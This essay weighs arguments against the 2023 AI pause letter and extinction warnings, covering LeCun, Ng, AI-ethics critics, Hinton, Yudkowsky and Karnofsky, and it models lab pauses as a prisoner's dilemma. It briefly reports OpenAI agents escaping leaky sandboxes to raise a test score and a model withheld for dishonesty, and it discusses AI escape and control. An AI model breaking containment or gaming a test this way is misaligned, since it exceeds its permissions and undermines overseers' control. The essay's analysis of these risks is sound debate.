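The Hugging Face breach supports this reply, since OpenAI's agents were only trying to get a higher test score. LeCun blamed the test environment. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He is probably right that the agents had no desire for power, and the breach is still a very long way from a takeover. But the people he disagrees with expected trouble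 to begin in just this way, with AI pursuing an ordinary goal by means that nobody had approved.

On control, LeCun also thought it very unlikely that people would be smart enough to build a superintelligent system but not smart enough to give it good objectives.

In today's systems, these are separate skills. OpenAI built GPT-6.1 Astra but failed to make it honest enough to release. LeCun could fairly reply that OpenAI caught the problem in time, and that he expects future systems to have a different, more controllable design. Nobody has yet built such a system at human level, so that part of his argument is untested.

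### Asilomar and the off switch

Ng rejected the comparison with the 1975 Asilomar conference. He said biologists then were working with monkey viruses and there was a real risk that a new disease would escape, so he thought their containment rules were a good idea. He saw no realistic risk of "AI escape", because a machine would have to outwit billions of people who did not want it to harm them, which he considered implausible for decades and perhaps centuries. He added that governments can make companies shut down their servers but cannot shut off a virus after its release.

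The last point is a good one for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but it fails for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*, Faisal (2026) recalls Amodei's 2023 warning to Congress that nobody can monitor or take back a model after its developer publishes the weights. Ng and LeCun are both prominent defenders of open models, so they cannot rely on the off switch as a general safeguard.

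A more limited kind of escape was also much easier than Ng supposed, because OpenAI's agents had to get past only one company's precautions.

Ng also did not think competing labs could carry out a pause, and many people who shared the drafters' fears agreed. He thought a legal ban would be "really terrible innovation policy".

### The debates of June 2023

LeCun continued to dismiss the warnings after the extinction statement, which Meta's leaders did not sign. Two weeks later, he called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", according to Taylor's *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (2023).

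Ng was more curious about the other side. In June he recorded conversations with Hinton and Bengio, who had both signed the statement. Analytics India Magazine reported that he and Hinton discussed the need for AI researchers to reach a consensus, as climate scientists had. Ng's newsletter, The Batch, also covered Bengio's account of how rogue AIs with goals of their own might arise.

AI researchers never reached a consensus on the risks. Climate scientists had long records of measurements to agree on, but AI researchers were debating future systems they could not yet measure.

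On 22 June LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, debated Bengio and Max Tegmark at the Munk Debates, a Canadian series. The motion was that AI research and development "poses an existential threat". Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion. Munk Debates (2023) reported that 3% changed their opinions, while Global Nerdy gave LeCun and Mitchell's gain as 4%. LeCun and Mitchell won because the side that gains votes is the winner, but more than 60% of the audience still agreed with the motion.

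This is weak evidence about who had the better arguments. A few late arrivals or early departures could produce a change of that size. The motion also did not specify how likely the threat had to be, so a person who put the risk at 1% could have voted either way.

### Ng's search for a concrete danger

In the months after the extinction statement, Ng asked people who feared extinction how it would happen. He described their answers in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, his 2023 Halloween letter in The Batch. They mentioned someone using AI to make a bioweapon, or an AI wiping people out by accident. Ng found their arguments "frustratingly vague" and thought they came down to "it could happen". He said he could not prove them wrong, any more than he could prove that radio signals from Earth would not lead aliens here to destroy us.

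It is reasonable to want a mechanism, and many warnings lacked one. But Ng went further in December 2023, telling a US Senate forum that the chance of AI causing human extinction was about one in 10 million over a century (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). Vague arguments are a reason to be unsure, but one in 10 million is an extremely confident estimate. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that Ng is badly wrong about AI, and that the risk in that case is 1%. The overall risk is then at least 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, which is a hundred times his figure.

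Ng also thought the fear was doing harm. High school students taking courses designed by an AI Fund portfolio company had said they were apprehensive about AI because they had heard it might cause extinction. That is a real harm, but a few worried students are weak evidence that the harm is large.

A year later, in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Ng tried to explain why knowledgeable people held such views. He wrote that some had commercial motives, such as a company's wish for rules that would burden its competitors, and that others gave a mild warning, enjoyed the attention and became more alarmist. He also mentioned commitment and consistency bias, the tendency to stand by what one has already said in public.

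This bias would affect sceptics just as much. By then Ng and LeCun had been publicly dismissing the danger for well over a year, and either would have found it embarrassing to change his mind. But Bengio gave up a position he had held for most of his career. Ng at least acknowledged that other people's motives are hard to guess and said he preferred to argue about the merits of particular policies.

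### Their forecasts in late 2026

Some of what Ng and LeCun said in April 2023 was a forecast that events could prove wrong.

| Forecast in April 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Language models "can't really plan at all" (LeCun) | Overtaken: AI agents now carry out long tasks with many steps |
| Simply scaling up language models will not produce human-level AI (LeCun) | Not settled: labs have added new training methods as well as scale |
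| AGI is probably decades away (Ng and LeCun) | Not settled, but several of the reasons they gave have failed |
| There is no realistic risk of AI escape (Ng) | Wrong about small escapes; no AI has escaped human control altogether |
| Governments could quickly shut down a harmful system (Ng) | Not tested on a system that resists or on widely copied weights |
| Other developers will soon match OpenAI's models (LeCun) | Right |

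LeCun agreed with many signatories that human-level AI was coming, but disagreed about how soon it would arrive and how hard it would be to control. In 2023 he said there was "no question" that machines would match or surpass people in every domain within the next few decades. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) also expresses no doubt that this will happen, but says it will take a few conceptual breakthroughs.

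He may also have been right that large language models (LLMs) needed something besides scale. He now describes systems that generate many candidate answers and pick the best as "no longer pure LLMs." But the need for new ideas is not very reassuring if researchers find them quickly, and if the missing idea was a way to make models reason, OpenAI had its first convincing results within months of the April discussion.

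LeCun favors "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video, and can predict the results of their actions. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought such systems might take about a decade to mature. That would be a short time to work out how to control machines with the understanding he says today's models lack.

Nobody can yet rule out that AGI will take 30 or 50 years, since fewer than four have passed since 2023 and people still disagree about what would count as AGI. But by late 2026 AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics and was helping to build its successors. Anyone who still expects AGI to take 50 years needs better reasons than those Ng and LeCun gave in 2023.

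Other parts of their case were value judgements, which events could not refute. LeCun thought the pursuit of knowledge should be free unless somebody could point to real harm. Ng put great weight on the benefits that a pause would delay. Someone who accepts every entry in the table could still agree with both of them, or could think that even a small chance of extinction outweighs several years of better software.

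### LeCun and Ng on the 2026 slowdown

LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025 and co-founded AMI Labs, which develops world models. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that Meta had turned to catching up on language models, driven by people who believed that scaling them would lead to AGI. LeCun had publicly rejected this belief while he worked there, so he was not just repeating his employer's view, but his new company's prospects now depend on his being right.

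On 12 October 2026, LeCun rejected the call for slower development at an event in Seoul, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He called an AI takeover science fiction and said current systems were not smart enough to control humanity. Outside mathematics and software development, he said, they only reproduced knowledge people had already accumulated. Those exceptions are awkward for his argument because AI research consists largely of mathematics and software, the skills an AI would need to help build a more capable one.

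LeCun also said that AI advances gradually in many fields, so no superhuman system would appear suddenly and take over. He thought developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft if proper safety standards were in place. But jets are safe because regulators certify them and can ground them, and Amodei had used the aircraft industry as his example when he asked for government power to block AI releases.

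LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents, which he considered "totally preventable". He also said that many labs lacked a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If he is right about that, the labs are poorly suited to supervise themselves, and slowing down while they fix their security seems sensible.

LeCun's attacks on his opponents have become much more personal. He called Amodei "deluded" and "crazy" in the same interview. In November, Faisal reported, he wrote that Amodei had always exaggerated dangers "so that open models would be made illegal". Anthropic says it never sought a ban. At the VivaTech conference, he brought up the printing press again and accused those who would block AI of being "medieval obscurantist", according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*.

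Ng's position has changed just as little. In September he told Bloomberg TV that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science", Constantin reported. He thought the industry was stoking fear to get publicity and shape regulation, as he believed it had earlier in the boom. The latest wave of warnings had begun when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, looked into the posts that followed and found that people were imitating one another rather than running a coordinated campaign.

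### Other opponents of a slowdown

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, took a similar position to Ng and LeCun in 2026. Hong (2026) reports in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* that Huang said there was "a 0% chance" of an AI doomsday and suggested that AI leaders who called for a slowdown had ulterior motives. Nobody could have evidence that the chance is exactly zero. Huang also sells the chips that labs would buy more slowly if they slowed down, so an argument from motives counts against him at least as much as against the leaders he criticized.

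*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Huang as saying that market forces already make companies careful and that "we don't need any new laws". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a more substantial version of this argument. He wrote that every lab had both the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and that companies faced "significant liability" for harm. Liability does discourage ordinary accidents, but it works badly for a disaster too large for any company to pay for, and it can't work for extinction because nobody would be left to sue.

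Michael I. Jordan, an influential machine learning researcher, told Cerf (2026) in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* that "superintelligence" was a science-fiction term. He did not mind people discussing it, but he thought it was very harmful for the topic to dominate public debate. He described many of the worried employees at AI companies as naive 25-year-olds who do no engineering work. That may be true of some of them, but it does not explain why Hinton and Bengio are worried.

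At Microsoft, Satya Nadella took a middle position. Huamani reports that Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" and outside evaluators inside the labs, but did not want "a handful of entities" to control the process. Mustafa Suleyman, head of the company's AI division, shared the aim of developing advanced AI safely, but complained that Anthropic treated its model Claude too much like a person, which he thought made the risks worse.

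## AI ethics researchers: the case that the warnings were a distraction

Ng and LeCun thought the warnings were exaggerated and wanted governments to leave AI research alone. Critics in AI ethics agreed that the warnings were exaggerated but wanted much tighter control of AI companies. They studied harm that AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and the exploitation of workers, and thought both the pause letter and the extinction statement drew attention away from it.

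### The Stochastic Parrots authors

The pause letter's first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. A "stochastic parrot" is a program that strings together likely words without understanding them. The paper criticised ever larger language models for their biases and environmental harm, and it contributed to Google's decision to fire Gebru, who had co-led the company's AI ethics team.

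The letter's drafters cited the paper as evidence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, although Bender and her co-authors did not think language models had such intelligence. Fortune reported that Bender thought the letter fed the hype about AI. She said the harms she had written about never came from AI being too powerful.

On 31 March 2023 the four replied together in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru had founded. They wrote that the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes the three harms they considered most pressing: companies exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, an explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few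 hands.

The ethics researchers supported some of the letter's proposals, such as identifying synthetic media. According to *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter* (Coldewey, 2023), they also wanted laws that would hold companies accountable for their products' outputs and require them to disclose their training data and model architectures.

Such a disclosure rule would have helped supporters of a pause. Mitchell complained that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Outsiders who knew GPT-4's size and the amount of data used to train it could have estimated its training compute and proposed a numerical threshold.

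The four also blamed the letter's priorities on longtermism, the view that protecting people in the far future is among the most important moral tasks. Mitchell said the letter's account of AI benefited the institute's supporters, and the Musk Foundation was a major donor. This may explain some of the institute's interests, but it does not fit the signatories very well, since most of those the MIT students interviewed did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. People can also fear a disaster without caring about the far future, because it could kill people alive today.

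### Kapoor and Narayanan on the pause letter

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, had replied two days earlier on AI Snake Oil with *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed that misinformation, the effect on jobs, and safety were three of the main risks of AI. But they thought the letter described a speculative version of each risk and ignored the version that was already hurting people.

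| Risk | Version in the letter | Version they considered more urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Machines flood the world with propaganda | People trust wrong answers; CNET found errors in 41 of 77 financial articles drafted by an automated tool |
| Jobs | AI automates all of them | Companies use artists' work without payment, and workers filtered toxic text for ChatGPT for under $2 an hour |
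| Safety | Nonhuman minds replace us or take control | Attackers hijack AI assistants to leak data, shut down systems or spread worms |

They argued that getting people to see propaganda is harder than writing it. They knew of no prominent case of anyone using an open model to write disinformation, though open models that could do so had been available for some time.

The contrast between security risks and loss of control has held up less well. The Hugging Face breach was a security failure, as the critics had warned, but it was also a small loss of control, because OpenAI's agents broke in without any attacker hijacking them. Better containment would have helped with both problems.

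Kapoor and Narayanan also thought trying to contain AI like nuclear weapons was a mistake, because the knowledge was widespread and costs were falling. A compressed version of Meta's LLaMA model, roughly as capable as GPT-3, already ran on a 2020 MacBook Air. That shows how quickly older capabilities spread, but the letter was about training models more powerful than GPT-4, which only a few companies could afford.

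They preferred product safety and consumer protection rules that differed between, say, search engines and medical tools. Like LeCun's proposal to regulate products, these rules would do little about a model that causes harm before its release.

### The essay on the extinction statement

On 30 May, the day the extinction statement appeared, Narayanan published a second reply with the philosopher Seth Lazar and Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, a research and teaching group. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), they accepted that recent advances might have raised the chance of some future system going rogue and killing everyone. But they denied that preventing this was a global priority, arguing that a priority should be urgent as well as important.

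They argued that if existing AI systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, the industry leaders who had signed should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. If the danger was further off and depended on an unpredictable scientific advance, they argued, more immediate harms should come first.

The dilemma leaves out a danger that may be ten years away but would take that long to prepare for. Brauner and Chan, who had helped draft the extinction statement and collect signatures, made this point in TIME that August. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* argued that even twenty years was little time to build global governance.

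Lazar and his co-authors also thought that a "rogue human" using AI was a more likely danger than a rogue AI, and would arrive much sooner. They wanted institutions that would reduce existing harms and be ready for new ones. That advice has held up better than their ranking of the risks. In 2026, Amodei was still asking for the outside evaluators and legal powers that such institutions might have provided.

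### Four objections

These critics often made four complaints together:

- Talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms.
- It flatters the companies' products.
- It moves responsibility from people to machines.
- It leaves decisions with those who caused the problem.

These complaints depend on different evidence, and a person can accept one and reject the rest. Only the complaint about attention has been tested by experiment.

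### Flattering the products

Kapoor and Narayanan called the letter "criti-hype", meaning criticism that accepts a company's claims about its product's power and so helps advertise it. The letter cited OpenAI's own paper on GPT-4 as evidence that AI was becoming competitive with humans. Much of the excitement about GPT-4 concerned its exam results, which Kapoor and Narayanan thought were a poor measure of its usefulness at work.

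Sarah Myers West said in AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and Several Other Technologists Call for a Pause* that AI companies were overhyping their products, and the Federal Trade Commission had warned them the month before about making false claims.

The Future of Life Institute answered in its FAQ that AI systems were becoming general, and that many leading scientists thought AGI was achievable. It admitted that it might be wrong, but said the consequences would be profound if it was right.

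The critics had a good case about GPT-4, which could pass a bar exam but not do a lawyer's job. Their case is much weaker now that AI has proved famous mathematical conjectures and the labs use it to build its successors. A company may still profit from a frightening claim about its product even if the claim is true.

### Shifting responsibility

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", objected to statements like "AI could wipe out humanity" because they leave out the companies and decisions involved. They argued that people choose to build and release these systems and should answer for the results.

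The objection fits the extinction statement better than the pause letter. The statement's 22 words don't mention any person or company, whereas the letter blamed labs for racing to build more powerful AI and called for liability for harm caused by AI.

Brauner and Chan's examples show why blaming people is necessary but not always enough. An American health system used an algorithm to direct care to the patients who needed it most. The algorithm measured need by past spending, and because less had been spent on Black patients, it discriminated against them. Its designers were responsible but had not intended this, and holding them accountable would not by itself have taught them how to write a better objective. The same is true of OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach.

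### Who decides

Timnit Gebru and her Stochastic Parrots co-authors rejected the idea that society must adapt to whatever "a few privileged individuals" decide to build. They wrote that the race towards larger models was "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive", so people could change more than its speed. Lazar and colleagues asked whether a democratic majority anywhere wanted superhuman systems. They distrusted leaders who wanted to profit from bringing people fire and also "be trusted as the firefighters", and suspected that the regulation those leaders favoured would entrench their power.

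The pause letter also opposed leaving such questions to tech leaders, but it called on the labs to act first and on governments only if the labs did not. The extinction statement proposed no change in who decides.

This objection, unlike the charge of hype, becomes stronger as AI becomes more powerful. If the systems are as dangerous as Altman and Amodei said in 2026, it matters more that their companies decide when to train the next one. Outside evaluators can now see more of that work but cannot stop it.

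### Drawing attention from present harms

Myers West said that the letter's focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". Alex Hanna and Bender made a similar argument in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American, pointing to wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography. According to Techdirt, Narayanan tweeted that the long-term concerns were valid but that people had "repeatedly strategically deployed" them to divert attention.

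The Future of Life Institute denied that it was ignoring present harms, among which it listed discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers. It said it had supported the EU's AI Act and other measures against these harms, and wrote, "These are not mutually exclusive challenges." When the extinction statement came out, Dan Hendrycks gave much the same answer about bias, misinformation and cyberattacks. He described the choice as "yes/and" rather than "either/or", and said societies could manage several risks at once.

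Some critics of the companies agreed. Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, joined Gebru in signing a new statement against AI harms. In VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, Nelson cites a policy group she belonged to, which thought both present harms and uncertain future ones deserved urgent attention.

The "yes/and" approach works for some remedies but not others. Brauner and Chan proposed independent audits, which can catch both a biased system and one that evades human control. But paying artists for their work would do nothing to prevent extinction, and tracking computing power would not help someone the police had wrongly arrested. Those measures compete with each other for money and lawmakers' time.

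The philosopher Huw Price thought the critics had misunderstood how to manage risk. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) is a reply to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He suggested the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk of extinction.

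By this standard, critics need to be extremely sure before they dismiss the danger. Ng's estimate of one in 10 million would be only just low enough. But Price's principle is about taking a risk seriously and doesn't settle how much of a limited budget the risk should get, so Lazar and colleagues could accept it and still want to spend most of the money on present harms.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

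Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested whether news about extinction makes people less worried about present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they reported three online experiments conducted between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

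The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, another read five about its immediate risks, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

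The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows those ratings.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
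| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they ran many tests, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Only one of the seven changes was negative. Its adjusted p-value was just above 0.05, and the third experiment, which was larger, did not reproduce the change. People in every group of that experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

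The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which people who read about extinction stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but they don't prove that there is no such effect. Participants read a few headlines once and answered immediately, while the critics were worried about months of news coverage. The control group had also lived through a year of extinction warnings before the experiments began, so it may already have been affected.

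A person can also raise both ratings without giving anything up, but a parliament has limited time and a research funder has limited money. The critics complained mostly about such institutions, which the experiments did not study. To test that complaint, researchers would have to compare hearings, grants and enforcement with what would have happened without the warnings, which nobody can observe directly.

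The evidence on legislation gives the critics mixed support at best. American state legislators introduced 700 AI-related bills in 2024 and passed dozens. In Britain, the House of Lords concluded that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Lawmakers were evidently still paying attention to ordinary harms, though they might have done more about them without the warnings of extinction.

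Warnings of extinction did not especially move the public either. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, in which existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. The test came before public concern surged in September 2026, so messages about extinction might be more effective now.

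### "AI as Normal Technology"

By 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had developed their criticism into a general theory. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. They argued that new methods may appear suddenly, but companies need time to turn them into products, and organisations need more time to change how they work. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, partly because owners had to redesign their factories around it.

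They called catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, by which they meant that the true risk might be zero and that further research could reveal whether it is. Their example was an asteroid that astronomers thought had about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until more measurements settled the matter. Nuclear war is different, because no amount of observation now will show whether it will happen.

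"AI as Normal Technology" argues that if AI is a normal technology, risks such as inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power are far more important than catastrophic ones. It also argues that anyone is unlikely to give real power to a system that takes commands too literally. A robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might steal them, but its owners would then shut it down and redesign it.

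AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objected to treating speculative risks as a separate category and then giving them low priority. The asteroid example supports this objection, since astronomers kept measuring while they were still unsure whether the risk was real. Narayanan and Kapoor also wanted governments to reduce uncertainty, so they disagreed with their critics less about research than about whether to restrict companies before the results were in.

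Their theory had mixed success in 2026. OpenAI stopped training one misbehaving model and withheld another, much as they would have predicted for a faulty product. But they had expected risks to come mainly from deployment, and the Hugging Face breach happened before any release. A lab can also use a new model for its own research without waiting for the rest of the economy to adapt.

### The argument with Derek Thompson

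In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson discussed the theory in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He agreed that AI had so far affected the economy like a normal technology, with unemployment below 5%. But he thought its capacity for cyberattacks and biological weapons was abnormal, because new abilities surprised even its developers. He thought this could justify stopping companies from releasing dangerous models.

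Kapoor and Narayanan replied two weeks later in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They conceded that slow adoption offers no protection against criminals, who can use AI without first reorganising a company. But they thought restricting access to AI would fail, because AI had no equivalent of enriched uranium to control and rivals could match the best models within months. They wanted governments to invest in resilience, for example by using AI to find security flaws in hospitals and power grids and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

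Kapoor and Narayanan were suspicious of restrictions based on expected rather than demonstrated harm, and of those that burden toolmakers for crimes committed with their tools. This sets them somewhat apart from the other critics of 2023. Bender, Gebru and their Stochastic Parrots co-authors wanted companies to answer for their products' outputs, and Narayanan's essay with Lazar and Howard had said that building good institutions "definitely means applying the precautionary principle". In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan still allowed for precaution but demanded a stronger case for it.

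*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, suggested that Kapoor and Narayanan's theory was popular mainly because people wanted it to be true. That may be so, but people's reasons for liking a theory don't determine whether it is right. Kapoor and Narayanan had themselves told readers of their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, not to adopt the theory merely because GPT-5 had disappointed them.

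Kapoor and Narayanan also accepted evidence of rapid progress. On 22 May, in a post with three colleagues, they examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916. They complained that Google had not released the prompt, code or logs, but agreed that agents could now work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

Their case for resilience also gives a reason to value a slowdown. They wrote that giving defenders early access to new models could help them prepare, even if it gave them only a few extra months. But they admitted that the US government had done little to make the country more resilient, so there was no guarantee that anyone would use the time well.

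## Researchers who shared the concern but thought a six-month pause would fail

Geoffrey Hinton, Eliezer Yudkowsky and several others did not sign the pause letter, although, unlike many of its critics, they thought AI could cause a catastrophe. Some expected rival labs or China to ignore a pause, some thought six months was far too short, and some thought a pause would make AI more dangerous. A better-designed pause could have addressed several of these objections.

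### Hinton, Yudkowsky and Aaronson

Hinton announced at the start of May 2023 that he had left Google. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*, he said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had "acted very responsibly". He was now free to support a pause, but he told Reuters that a pause was "utterly unrealistic", according to Fortune (2023). He considered AI an existential risk close enough that people should already be working very hard on it. But he told CNN that China would not stop if the United States did. On 5 May he wrote on Twitter that the possible benefits were so great that development should continue, with comparable resources going into safety.

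MIT Sloan reports that Hinton thought it might be rational to stop developing AI but naive to expect it, since nobody could stop Google from competing with Microsoft. This prediction about companies and governments leaves open whether a pause would be good if they agreed to one. His own proposal that companies spend half their resources on safety had the same weakness, because a company that did so would fall behind a competitor that spent a twentieth.

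Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. In the TIME essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published on 29 March, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that he respected the signatories and that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but he wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips that labs use for training, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the compute anyone could use for a training run and lower the cap over the years as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the others should be willing to destroy it with an airstrike.

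Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was spending the year at OpenAI on the theory of AI safety, was less sure of the danger. He did not dismiss the idea that advanced AI might eventually need the same safeguards as nuclear weapons, and said that one major human tragedy caused by a generative model might be enough to make him support a pause. But first Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, put four questions to the signatories:

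- Would their argument also have justified pausing the printing press, radio or the internet?
- Why six months, and not six weeks or six years?
- How would anyone know when it was safe to resume?
- How could people who had recently ridiculed GPT as unimpressive now call it an existential danger?

Aaronson thought Yudkowsky could answer all four questions. Yudkowsky would say that AI differs from the printing press because it could become to people what people are to orangutans, and that a six-month pause is far too short but better than nothing. He would say that AI development can safely resume when researchers understand AI well enough to explain mathematically why it won't do anything bad, and that GPT-4 is terrifying because it is extremely impressive. Aaronson was confused by signatories who believed none of this.

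His last question is less damaging than he thought, because an unimpressive system can still do harm if millions of people trust it or criminals find a use for it. Most of the signatories the MIT students interviewed were worried about that kind of harm. His question about the printing press is harder for them to answer, because misinformation and lost jobs are reasons to regulate a technology but not obviously to stop developing it.

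Aaronson's plan to wait for a tragedy has the same weakness as LeCun's seat-belt argument, because people might not survive the first tragedy to learn from it.

### The debate of September 2023

Six months after the letter, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate about pausing AI on the Effective Altruism Forum. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, all the participants thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about what a pause was, whether it was possible and whether it would help. Most had in mind a government-enforced pause of more than six months, so only some of their arguments apply to the letter.

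In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would raise the risk of catastrophe by making alignment research worse, increasing the chance of a sudden jump in capability, and pushing AI development underground and into countries with looser rules. Belrose wanted people to compare the world as it is with the pause that real governments would produce, rather than with an ideal one.

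The following month, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, published *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023). He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers built very powerful systems soon. If it were up to him, the world would pause immediately, and the pause would cover better algorithms and the manufacture of advanced chips as well as training. He thought the pause might have to last decades, perhaps with small steps forward in between.

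But Karnofsky was unsure about the "partial pause" that campaigners might get instead. He thought an American law against training runs larger than the current maximum would probably be good if it had broad public support, even with weak enforcement at first and no agreement with other countries. He thought an executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next president was likely to cancel it. During such a pause, algorithms and chips would keep improving, and development might then restart faster than ever.

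Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. One reader asked whether these ties explained why he supported company scaling policies over an immediate pause. They may have had some influence, but the pause he said he would choose would have cost both companies far more than the one in the letter.

### Why each lab keeps training

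A small table can show Hinton's point about Google and Microsoft. Suppose labs A and B each decide whether to pause or train a stronger model. Each outcome has a score for each lab, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's score first. The scores are based on the assumption that a lab most wants to train while its competitor pauses, prefers a joint pause to a race, and least wants to pause alone.

| | B pauses | B trains |
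|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A trains** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by training. If B trains, A gets 1 by pausing and 2 by training. So A does better by training whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both train and get 2, although each would get 3 if both paused.

A promise to pause changes none of these numbers, since each lab still gains by breaking it, but verification does. Suppose both labs agree to pause, and an inspector catches a cheat with probability *p*. The other lab then resumes training at once, so that both end up with 2. A lab that cheats can expect

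4 × (1 − *p*) + 2 × *p* = 4 − 2*p*.

That is less than 3 whenever *p* is greater than one half. With these scores, the pause holds if an inspector is more likely than not to catch cheating early.

However, the inspector cannot get the pause started. If A is convinced that B will cheat, A expects 1 + *p* from pausing and 2 from training, so A trains. A fine for any lab that trains would solve this, because once the expected fine exceeds one point, pausing is better whatever the competitor does. This is the argument for the letter's fallback plan of a government moratorium, and for Pichai's remark that a pause would need governments.

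The scores may also be wrong. A lab leader who believed the next model might kill everyone should not give a 4 to training it alone. If training alone scored less than the 3 for a joint pause, each lab would gladly pause as long as it knew the other had. The Future of Life Institute's staff assumed something like this when they wrote that labs would privately welcome a pause. The labs would then have needed reliable information about one another more than they needed fines.

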